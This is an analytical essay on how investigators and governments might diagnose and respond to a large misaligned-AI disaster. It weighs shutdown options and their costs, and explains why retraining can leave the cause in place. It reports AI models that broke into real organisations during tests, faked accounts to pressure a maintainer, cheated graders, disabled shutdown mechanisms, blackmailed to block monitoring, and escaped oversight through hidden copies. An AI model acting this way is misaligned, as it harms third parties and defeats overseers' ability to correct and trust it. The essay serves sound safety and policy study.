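After a trillion-dollar AI disaster, investigators might have only missing money or a broken payment network to examine, and many people and machines that could be responsible. Investigators of the second 737 MAX crash, by contrast, had flight data, wreckage and an aircraft type to suspect. To recognise misaligned AI as the cause, someone has to notice the loss, find that an AI system caused it, and show that the system's objectives led it to act as it did. Then people with the authority to act have to accept the finding. Investigators who can't complete these steps will usually still settle on some explanation, and that explanation will determine what people try to fix.

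### From the loss to a diagnosis

Slow theft can look like fraud or poor bookkeeping, and sabotage can look like a run of faulty parts. Victims can miss even a direct break-in. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

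If the victims do notice, they may not suspect an AI. A system that logs in with stolen passwords leaves much the same traces as a human thief, so the police will first suspect ordinary crime. If the attack is skilful, intelligence agencies will suspect a hostile state, and they may well be right. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an AI-run spying operation that the company traced to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company could see what the spies were doing because they were using its model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have had records of what they did.

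Tracing the behaviour to the system's objectives is harder still. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes misalignment, where a system knowingly violates its user's intentions, from a mistake, where it causes harm without realising. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. A simple filter that asks a person to approve deletions should be enough if the model was only trying to make a program run faster, but if it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter.

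The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. After enough cases like this, investigators have good reason to doubt the next claim of misalignment, even if it is true. A capable misaligned system would also tend to act where it had a plausible excuse.

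Investigators might trace the behaviour correctly and still draw the wrong lesson. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reported that outside researchers concluded the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents were trying to trick the program that marked their answers. Investigators could treat this only as cheating and respond with a better test, even if the agents were also seeking power. A system that seeks power will usually want it for some ordinary goal, which could be a higher score.

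| Diagnosis | What might suggest it | Remedy it would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crime | Stolen passwords, shell companies | Arrests, frozen accounts, stricter identity checks |
| Hostile state | A skilful attack on an important target | Sanctions, retaliation, stronger national defences |
| Human misuse of AI | Harmful instructions from a user | Banned accounts, filters on requests |
| Misconfiguration | Access that nobody meant to give | Closed connections, tighter permissions |
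| A system that was "too stupid" | Confused reasoning, strange errors | A more capable model |
| Misaligned power-seeking | Unauthorised gains in access or resources, even when the limits were clear | Shutdown, a search for copies, different training, limits on similar systems |

Some of these remedies, such as freezing accounts and tightening permissions, would help a little even if the diagnosis were wrong, because they hinder a power-seeking AI as well as a thief. But replacing a system that seemed too stupid with a more capable one could make things much worse, since the new system might have the same objectives and be better at pursuing them. A government that blamed a rival state might also speed up its own AI programme.

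The company that built the system will often hold most of the evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* warns that the developer will also face commercial and political pressure to produce a coherent story quickly. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on a total of six days at its premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Officials who wanted to know how the behaviour first arose would have needed a wider investigation.

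### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic changed its diagnosis within six weeks. In September 2026, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers the three break-ins it had disclosed in July and a fourth it had missed in its first search.

All four happened while the company was testing how well its Claude models could hack. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet accessible.

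Claude Mythos 5 tried to win by publishing a malicious software package that its fictional target would install. It needed an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the model tried first required a phone number, so it looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy one. That didn't work, but it eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted, opened the account and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI took it down. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's live database.

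The other models took different routes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
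- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

The harm was far below the trillion-dollar damage condition. Even if each of the four incidents had cost $10 million, which nothing in Anthropic's account suggests, the total would be 0.004% of that.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings.) The models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the company took this as evidence that the models believed it was one. On that diagnosis, the main remedies were to secure the test environments, monitor them more closely and tell the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

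The company later tested whether Mythos 5 could tell that the evidence came from real systems. When researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when they added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the replays.

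Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about harm while pursuing a task. The company still thought the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked real organisations once there.

A separate incident supports this reading. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was intentionally given internet access in that test, so misconfiguration could not explain the incident.

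Anthropic did not find a clear case of an AI trying to take power. The models stayed on their assigned tasks, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 did look for money, accounts and credentials that nobody had meant it to have, but only to find the hidden information. The company found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic also disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell they were being tested.

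One reassuring sign from July turned out to be weak evidence. Anthropic had pointed out that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped by itself, which suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July and published the new diagnosis 47 days later. It had full transcripts and could rerun the models as often as it liked. If potential damage were doubling every month, it would nearly triple in those 47 days.

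### Whose fault it was

News outlets described the incidents differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." The headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) gave the opposite impression. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026) reposted a passage in which The Register pointed out that the latest incident would have been a crime if a person had done it.

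The political scientist Deborah Stone studied disputes of this kind in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). Stone argued that a bad situation becomes a political problem when people come to see it as the result of human action rather than fate, and that the two sides compete to establish their version. She sorted the stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether they intended the result:

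- In an accident, nobody acted on purpose or intended the harm.
- In an intentional story, someone set out to cause it.
- In an inadvertent story, someone acted on purpose but did not intend the harm, perhaps through carelessness.
- In a mechanical story, someone's intentions are carried out through an intermediary, such as a machine.

Misaligned power-seeking does not fit easily into any of these categories. The system acts on purpose, but its developer does not intend the result. Stone counted machines that run out of control as accidents, along with the weather. A headline about an AI that "went rogue" may therefore sound like an accusation but leave no person to blame.

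The choice of story also determines who gets to fix the problem. A developer would probably prefer to call the disaster an accident, which would leave the repair to its own engineers. Victims seeking compensation would prefer to blame carelessness. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported Senator Josh Hawley's version of this at a September 2026 hearing on AI agents, "if you break it, you pay for it". Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wanted Congress to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Stone thought that complicated explanations do badly in politics because they offer no single person to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. An account that combined a bad objective, a careless test and commercial pressure could therefore lose to a simpler one even if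 it were accurate.

People can sometimes correct a problem without agreeing on its cause. If developers had to pay for all the harm their systems did, they would have reason to prevent misaligned power-seeking, whatever a court thought had caused the harm. That incentive is weaker if the loss is more than the company could ever pay, as a trillion dollars would be for most.

### One large disaster or 10,000 small ones

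Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied how disasters change what governments pay attention to. In *After Disaster* (1997), he described focusing events as sudden and fairly rare. They harm a particular place or group of people, or suggest that it could suffer worse harm, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time.

Several weeks without a major payment network would easily qualify. Officials would know that something was wrong, and AI would be on the agenda as soon as investigators traced the disruption to an AI system. But Birkland found that attention alone was not enough to change policy. In the United States, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for better policies after each earthquake. Hurricanes had no comparable group and did less to change the debate. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in contrast, helped end more than a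 decade of deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

Organised groups of this kind already work on AI, including METR and AISI, and they have gained an audience after much smaller events. Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). METR's president testified at the Senate hearing, 71 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". These groups would probably have a diagnosis ready after a payment disaster, but so would banks, defence agencies and AI companies, and each might push for a different one.

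Ten thousand separate losses of $100 million would fit almost no part of Birkland's description. At ten a week, they would not be rare, and no one place or group would suffer most of them. Each would also get its own causal story. The shipping company that lost money to rented servers might call it embezzlement, and the hospital whose administrators were locked out might call it a software fault.

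If investigators correctly diagnosed 5% of these incidents, the public would hear of 500 cases over twenty years, or about one every two weeks, with total losses of $50 billion. That might be enough to start a debate about AI safety, but people would think the problem was a twentieth of its real size.

Scattered harms can become a political issue without one great disaster. In the early 1960s, Americans commonly blamed each fatal car crash on a bad driver. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the design of the cars, and in 1966 Congress made federal safety standards compulsory. But nobody disputed that these deaths involved cars, and the authorities already counted them. With AI, someone would first have to recognise that the incidents were connected.

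### What incident reports record

Current reporting rules would not reliably do that. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Purely financial harm generally has to exceed $1 billion in a single incident, so none of the 10,000 scattered losses would reach the threshold.

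The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Of the incidents the law covers, this is the closest to misaligned power-seeking, but a developer can report it only after working out that the model deceived it. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but it has no separate entry for the cause.

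The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, goes further by committing developers that sign it to include a root-cause analysis in their reports of serious incidents. The analysis covers the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The developer writes it, so if Anthropic had filed one in July 2026, the analysis would presumably have given the explanation that Anthropic withdrew in September.

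Even a complete set of reports would be hard to add up, because definitions of "loss of control" vary widely, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found. One US bill includes any system that operates beyond its intended scope, which would cover the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. An international group of researchers reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude them. Stix and colleagues warned that this confusion could make early warning shots harder to identify and lead people to raise false alarms.

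Public databases depend largely on news coverage, which rarely includes a model's reasoning or its full instructions. Investigators find much more when companies share their internal records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR used non-public information from four leading developers in its May 2026 review of 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

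### Why a large disaster might be easier to diagnose

A trillion-dollar loss would bring far more investigators and money than any of these cases. The outside researchers used about $400,000 of computing credits to study the Hugging Face attack. If governments and insurers spent 0.1% of a trillion-dollar loss on finding its cause, they would have 2,500 times as much. That could greatly improve the odds of completing all four steps from loss to accepted diagnosis. To illustrate with invented numbers, an 80% chance of getting each step right gives a 41% chance of getting all four right, while 95% per step gives 81%.

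AI systems can also leave better evidence than other causes of harm. Doctors had to compare thousands of smokers and non-smokers to show that cigarettes cause lung cancer, because they couldn't prove it from any single case. An AI company may have a record of every action a system took, along with the reasoning it wrote down. Unlike detectives with a human suspect, researchers can return the system to the moment before it did something harmful, change one piece of the information it had and see what it does.

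People may also be quick to blame AI. In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith pointed out that the public is often suspicious of strange new technology and that small accidents with nuclear power and self-driving cars caused a strong backlash. He expected a much bigger reaction than retraining if the head of an AI lab saw a system drawing up plans to kill everyone. He was less sure how people would react to less blatant behaviour.

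These advantages are greatest when a known company runs the system and keeps the logs. They mostly disappear if the system has copied itself onto other people's computers or can alter its own records. Written reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that read it. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about half when the model's reasoning was removed.

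Regulators may not need to wait for a finished diagnosis to act. They grounded the 737 MAX while its crashes were still under investigation. Governments could similarly order an AI system shut down before they understood its objectives, provided they knew which system to suspect and where it was running.

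## Shutting down the systems responsible

In June 2026, the US government knew both of these things about two AI models that worried it, and customers worldwide lost access to them within hours of its order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

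The government feared that people would use the models for hacking, not that the models would seek power. Still, few shutdowns will be easier, because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, the company obeyed, and customers could switch to other models.

After a trillion-dollar disaster, people might be unable to remove the systems responsible because copies were running where nobody knew about them. Or they might refuse to remove them because too much of the economy depended on them. Better tools for finding copies would do little to persuade a government that had already decided a shutdown was too expensive.

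### Copies, locations and infrastructure

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. If a misaligned system has copied itself onto other people's computers, switching off the developer's servers will not stop those copies. According to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article for British businesses, nearly all AI systems currently run in outside data centres, where an operator can disconnect them. Shutting down an AI on a device in somebody's office is harder, because it requires a connection to the device and an owner who does not block the command.

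Finding most of the copies may not be enough. If searchers have a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have a 37% chance of finding all of 1,000 copies, and about one chance in 22,000 of finding all of 10,000. In a real search these chances would not be independent, since one reliable way of recognising the system might reveal every copy at once. A single remaining copy would be much weaker than the thousands removed, but it could multiply again if it found enough computers to run on.

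*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops a system from doing more harm, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If people lift containment before neutralising the system, they may face nearly the same danger as before.

It may be hard to know when that point has come. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a copy remains, and a 20% chance that a remaining copy would reveal itself within six months. If six months passed without any sign of one, their estimate would fall only to 44%, and every extra month of containment would cost more money.

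A system that runs a port or part of an electricity grid can be hard to remove even if everyone knows where it is, because the operators may have no other way to provide the service. Carlsmith also considered a system that controls weapons powerful enough to make continued conflict extremely destructive. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A system whose damage stays hidden for years would have time to gain that control.

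### The "reset" and other emergency measures

The most drastic remedy is to shut down the internet or destroy every computer, which Carlsmith called a technological "reset". Shutting down the internet would make it much harder for copies of the AI to spread or work together, but they would still be on the machines. Destroying every computer would remove the copies, but also the equipment that runs hospitals, banks, power stations and chip factories. People would then have to rebuild all of this without the computers they now use to design and make new ones.

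*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines three measures against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers only measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulses, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concluded that the pulses might not be viable, partly because they could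 do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI.

Shutting down the internet would be difficult because nobody controls it from one place. Many of the largest network operators are outside the United States. The US has more influence over the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers are headquartered there. But Vermeer doubted that losing the directory would stop a capable AI. Physically disconnecting the whole internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, which Vermeer judged impossible in the time available. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. But people would then have to find and remove the AI by other means, without the internet to help them coordinate.

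Vermeer thought specialised AI tools were more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue system for computing power, and another would find and delete it. A program capable of deleting the rogue system might need as much independence as that system, and people could lose control of it too.

These options are for an extreme case. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be the obvious choice if people knew where the system was running. The table includes some of these milder measures and the harshest measure Gruetzemacher describes.

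| Measure | Main side effects | Who would need to act or agree |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model from customers | Customers lose the service | The developer, by choice or under a government order |
| Shut down one data centre | Local disruption | Its operator |
| Shut down cloud regions or parts of the network | Many services fail at once | National-security officials and operators, often in several countries |
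| Release AI tools to fight the system | The tools might escape control or cause other damage | One government, in principle |
| Shut down the internet | Disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces | Network operators and governments in many countries |
| Set off electromagnetic pulses | Widespread damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | One nuclear-armed government, in principle |
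| Shut down power and production | Billions of people could lose medical care, food or water | Political leaders at the highest level |

Gruetzemacher expects shutdown measures to become much more severe once a system has spread beyond a single data centre. Such a system is unlikely to be in only two or three, so officials may have to go straight from a local measure to a very disruptive one.

### Whether physical control of computers would be enough

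Aschenbrenner thought people would have a strong advantage because AI depends on chips and data centres, which governments can seize or destroy. He suggested that if a misaligned system began causing havoc, the US Navy could stop shipments of chips and fire missiles at the data centres the system was using. He argued that a system would need a large share of the world's computing power to take over, and he saw no reason why people would let it have that much. He also expected defenders to have many specialised AI systems, and did not think it would be very hard to tell one AI to fight another.

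Carlsmith agreed that tracking computing power would help people monitor the largest systems. But he replied that training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a trained system might need only a small share of the world's supply to be a serious threat. It might also be running outside the data centres that governments knew about, or be able to defend the known ones. Governments might also hesitate to attack a data centre, either because they were not convinced of the danger or because the political or military consequences would be too severe. A data centre in a rival nuclear state would be an especially hard target.

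He was also less confident about setting one AI against another. The defenders' own AI might be misaligned too. To help it win, the defenders would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom, which would make it more dangerous if it turned against them.

Carlsmith thought humans would be in a good position if they could build aligned systems that kept up with the misaligned ones. If not, they would have to rely on other advantages, such as specialised tools, control of chips and existing armies. He expected those to be at best a temporary fix while AI kept improving.

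Vermeer's assessment gives some support to both Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith. A program hunting a rogue AI could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices. Aschenbrenner had this kind of advantage in mind, but the hunting program might be hard to control, as Carlsmith feared. Vermeer left out missile strikes on computing and power facilities because they would be difficult to carry out on a global scale.

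Physical control would probably do more to stop an escaped system from growing than to remove it. Carlsmith points out that if a system took enormous resources to train, improving it could take even more. Without large data centres, the system might struggle to produce a much stronger successor. This would help little if the existing system could already cause a catastrophe, but otherwise it could give people time to learn how to build aligned systems, so even a temporary fix might be enough.

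### Who can order a shutdown

The Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described as unprecedented. The department sent a type of letter that takes effect immediately, without public consultation. But Rozenshtein noted that it is far from clear whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The order was also poorly suited to stopping a misaligned system, because it covered only foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to identify them, Americans could have kept using the models. The order also applied to the company's foreign employees, who might include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

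Other governments also have gaps. According to NEPIC, British export controls would not directly stop a British company from using British AI. Computer Weekly reported that Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency. The European Union's AI Act lets authorities order the withdrawal of a high-risk system in some circumstances, but NEPIC warned that it is unclear how this would work if the system ran outside the EU. China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

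A government with all the powers it needed would still have to decide when to use them. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. In June, the administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was, even though they were discussing the same models. The administration said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

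### What a shutdown would cost

The harm from a shutdown depends on how much work people have handed over to AI and how easily they could take it back. NEPIC gives the example of an accountancy firm that relies on an AI agent to take on new clients, from checking that they meet legal requirements to setting up their billing. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. The firm probably couldn't recover its losses under its contract with the AI provider. Anthropic's standard terms, for instance, let Anthropic suspend a service that becomes illegal without compensating customers for their losses.

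NEPIC advises businesses to prepare by arranging to switch to another AI provider, older technology or manual work. Switching providers would not help if the government shut down every company's models, so a general shutdown could cost far more than separate shutdowns of each company would suggest. Stix and colleagues expected growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in high-stakes work, which could include running infrastructure and military systems. By the time APS systems exist, many organisations may have lost the staff and equipment needed to manage without AI.

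Even losing two models that had substitutes created pressure for a quick settlement. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted one partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before lifting the restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

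Suppose that after a trillion-dollar disaster, officials could stop all AI services for six months at a cost of $5 trillion, or about 9% of what the world produces in that time if annual output is $113 trillion. Suppose also that the shutdown would certainly prevent another disaster.

If officials saw a 50% chance of losing another $1 trillion, they would expect the shutdown to save $0.5 trillion. That is a tenth of its $5 trillion cost, so they would leave the systems running. But if they also saw a 5% chance of a loss valued at $200 trillion, the expected saving would rise to $10.5 trillion, easily enough to justify the shutdown.

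| Chance of a $200 trillion loss | Expected saving, including $0.5 trillion from smaller losses | Worth $5 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.5 trillion | No |
| 2% | $4.5 trillion | No |
| 3% | $6.5 trillion | Yes |
| 5% | $10.5 trillion | Yes |

The break-even point is 2.25%. Two officials who put the chance at 2% and 3% would disagree about the shutdown despite having almost the same view of the danger, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could settle which of them was right. The trillion dollars already lost matters to the calculation only as evidence about the next failure, because no decision can recover it.

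US agencies value each death at $10 million, so $200 trillion corresponds to 20 million deaths, and the deaths of all eight billion people would come to $80,000 trillion. A one in 18,000 chance of everyone dying would therefore justify the shutdown, and anyone who accepted Carlsmith's 40% chance of permanent disempowerment would probably find the decision easy. Officials who refused to shut the systems down would most likely expect the next failure to be about as bad as the last one.

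Officials could also refuse because they doubted a shutdown would work. A shutdown that costs $5 trillion is worthwhile only if it has at least a 48% chance of preventing the expected loss of $10.5 trillion. If officials thought hidden copies of the systems would survive and start again in month seven, they might reasonably decide against it.

The costs and benefits may also be split unevenly among countries. A country with a large AI industry might bear 40% of the cost of a shutdown, or $2 trillion, but expect only 10% of the benefit, or about $1 trillion in avoided losses. Its government would have a reason to refuse a shutdown even though the world as a whole would gain.

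The choice could be much easier if investigators knew which system was responsible. If they could shut it down for $0.2 trillion, the 50% chance of another trillion-dollar loss would be enough to justify doing so. Preparation would help too. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to authorise drastic measures if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand them. If backup systems cut the cost of the general shutdown from $5 trillion to $2 trillion, the break-even chance of a $200 trillion loss would fall from 2.25% to 0.75%.

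In 2025, RAND ran four two-hour exercises that give some evidence of how officials might approach such a decision. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Of the 50, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. They first had to respond to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were behind the attack and were spreading around the world.

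In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down systems that might be infected but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and ran the equipment, some of them abroad. They also asked for estimates of the social and economic side effects. But uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, even if disruptive.

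This is encouraging because it suggests officials might not wait for proof that the next failure would be worse. But no real money or jobs were at stake, and the scenario began with a sudden attack and visible deaths. Officials would have much less reason to fear what might happen next if the damage came as ten thousand scattered losses.

### Sharing power with systems that remain

If people can't remove a misaligned system, or decide not to, they may try to live with it. Carlsmith suggested that they might compromise with it or confine its influence to a limited area. For example, they might let it keep a group of data centres as long as it stayed out of everything else.

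Carlsmith doubted that such an arrangement would last. If a system had long-term goals and had already seized power that people could not take back, it would probably have reason to seek more, and it would still be around to look for opportunities. Even a 2% chance each year of gaining permanent control would add up to about a 45% chance within thirty years.

The arrangement could also end in humanity's favour. People might use the time to build aligned systems, replace vulnerable equipment or find a safer way to remove the AI. If each year they had a 4% chance of regaining full control and the system had a 2% chance of taking it, they would eventually win about two-thirds of the time. These odds would change as both sides became more capable, so a truce could be a good choice if people's defences were improving faster than the AI, but a very bad one if they were falling behind. A system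 with modest or short-term goals might not try to gain more power.

People could try to keep the AI contained indefinitely instead. Gruetzemacher considers leaving networks disconnected for good, or replacing all the computing and network equipment, which would give people almost complete confidence that the threat was gone. But he thinks people would be unlikely to do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence. If the AI showed no sign of activity, they would be strongly tempted to reconnect their old equipment.

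Some people might also come to want to keep the system. Carlsmith thought that misaligned systems might eventually operate in the open, with some human support or tolerance. A system that ran factories cheaply or designed useful medicines could make itself valuable to customers and governments that had no part in the original truce. The longer they relied on it, the more it would cost to remove, so a government that refused to pay $5 trillion at the start might have to pay much more ten years later.

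## Retraining that leaves the cause in place

A developer that has shut down a misaligned system will usually want to bring back a safer version, because customers will be asking for it and retraining the old system is likely to be much quicker than building a new one. Retraining doesn't change any copies that have escaped the developer's control. Even in the developer's own copies, it can stop the behaviour that caused the disaster without changing the objectives behind it.

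### How a developer would retrain the system

Engineers would first collect records of what went wrong, such as the system diverting money to rent servers and then lying about it, and write thousands of similar scenarios. They would run the system through these, have people or other AI models grade what it did, and adjust its parameters to make highly graded behaviour more likely. They might also train it to imitate examples of good behaviour. Then they would test it on new scenarios and put it back into service if it passed.

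Retraining can leave the cause of misbehaviour in place because graders see what a system does but not why, and they can penalise only the misbehaviour they catch. In Carlsmith's example, a system that developers penalise for lying may learn "don't tell lies that would get detected" rather than "don't lie". The training may even help it work out which lies people can detect.

Suppose a successful lie scores one point more than an honest answer, and a lie that graders catch scores five points less. Lying then raises the system's expected score whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in six. If developers increase the penalty to 50 points, lying raises the expected score only when that chance is below about 2%. The system will tell far fewer lies, but the ones it still tells will be those graders are least likely to catch. A large enough penalty would remove the incentive only if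 graders had some chance of catching each kind of lie.

Developers hope that training will change the objectives too, so that the system is honest even when nobody can check. But a system that has become honest and one that has only learned to avoid getting caught will give the same answers wherever graders look, and both will probably behave well for a while after redeployment. A year without incidents is good evidence that a clumsy system has been fixed, since it would otherwise have slipped up by then, but it is much weaker evidence for a capable system that can wait. Developers could therefore easily conclude that a repair had worked when it had not.

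Retraining can also fail without deception. A system may learn to behave well in situations like those it was trained on but keep its old behavior in others. Most of the experimental evidence concerns this simpler failure.

### Models that improve only in some situations

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Getting a high score without doing the task properly is called reward hacking. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. As the model learned to cheat, it became more willing to blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system, or to frame a colleague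 so that its own trading programme would expand.

The Anthropic researchers had found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but no longer went on to wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny also confirmed this, although they note that another group's 2026 replication found no benefit. The remedy works while the model is learning to cheat, so a developer who discovered the problem after a disaster would have to repeat that stage of training.

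Jose and Stastny also tried to put the same idea into the model beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This seemed to have worked when they questioned the model, which defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A developer who relied on asking the model what it believed would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

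In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a repair more like the one a developer would attempt after a disaster. They first trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, which is known to make models misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming. Then they trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations in which an assistant was helpful and honest. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers ten times as often.

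That rate was still only 0.41%. When the researchers instead mixed the two kinds of training data, with 90% insecure code, the resulting models gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same instruction, so the later training had probably removed most of the problem. Whether the rest matters depends on how widely people use the system. At 0.41%, a million requests a day with that kind of instruction would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers. The standard test would probably not reveal this. At a tenth of that rate, the 800 answers the researchers collected from each model would contain no misaligned answers about 72% of the time.

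Dubiński and colleagues deliberately trained the fault into their model, and they mostly measured what it said rather than what it did. But they report that the Anthropic study found something similar in a more realistic setting, where a reward-hacking model was still misaligned in some contexts after ordinary training on human feedback.

### Training only where someone is watching

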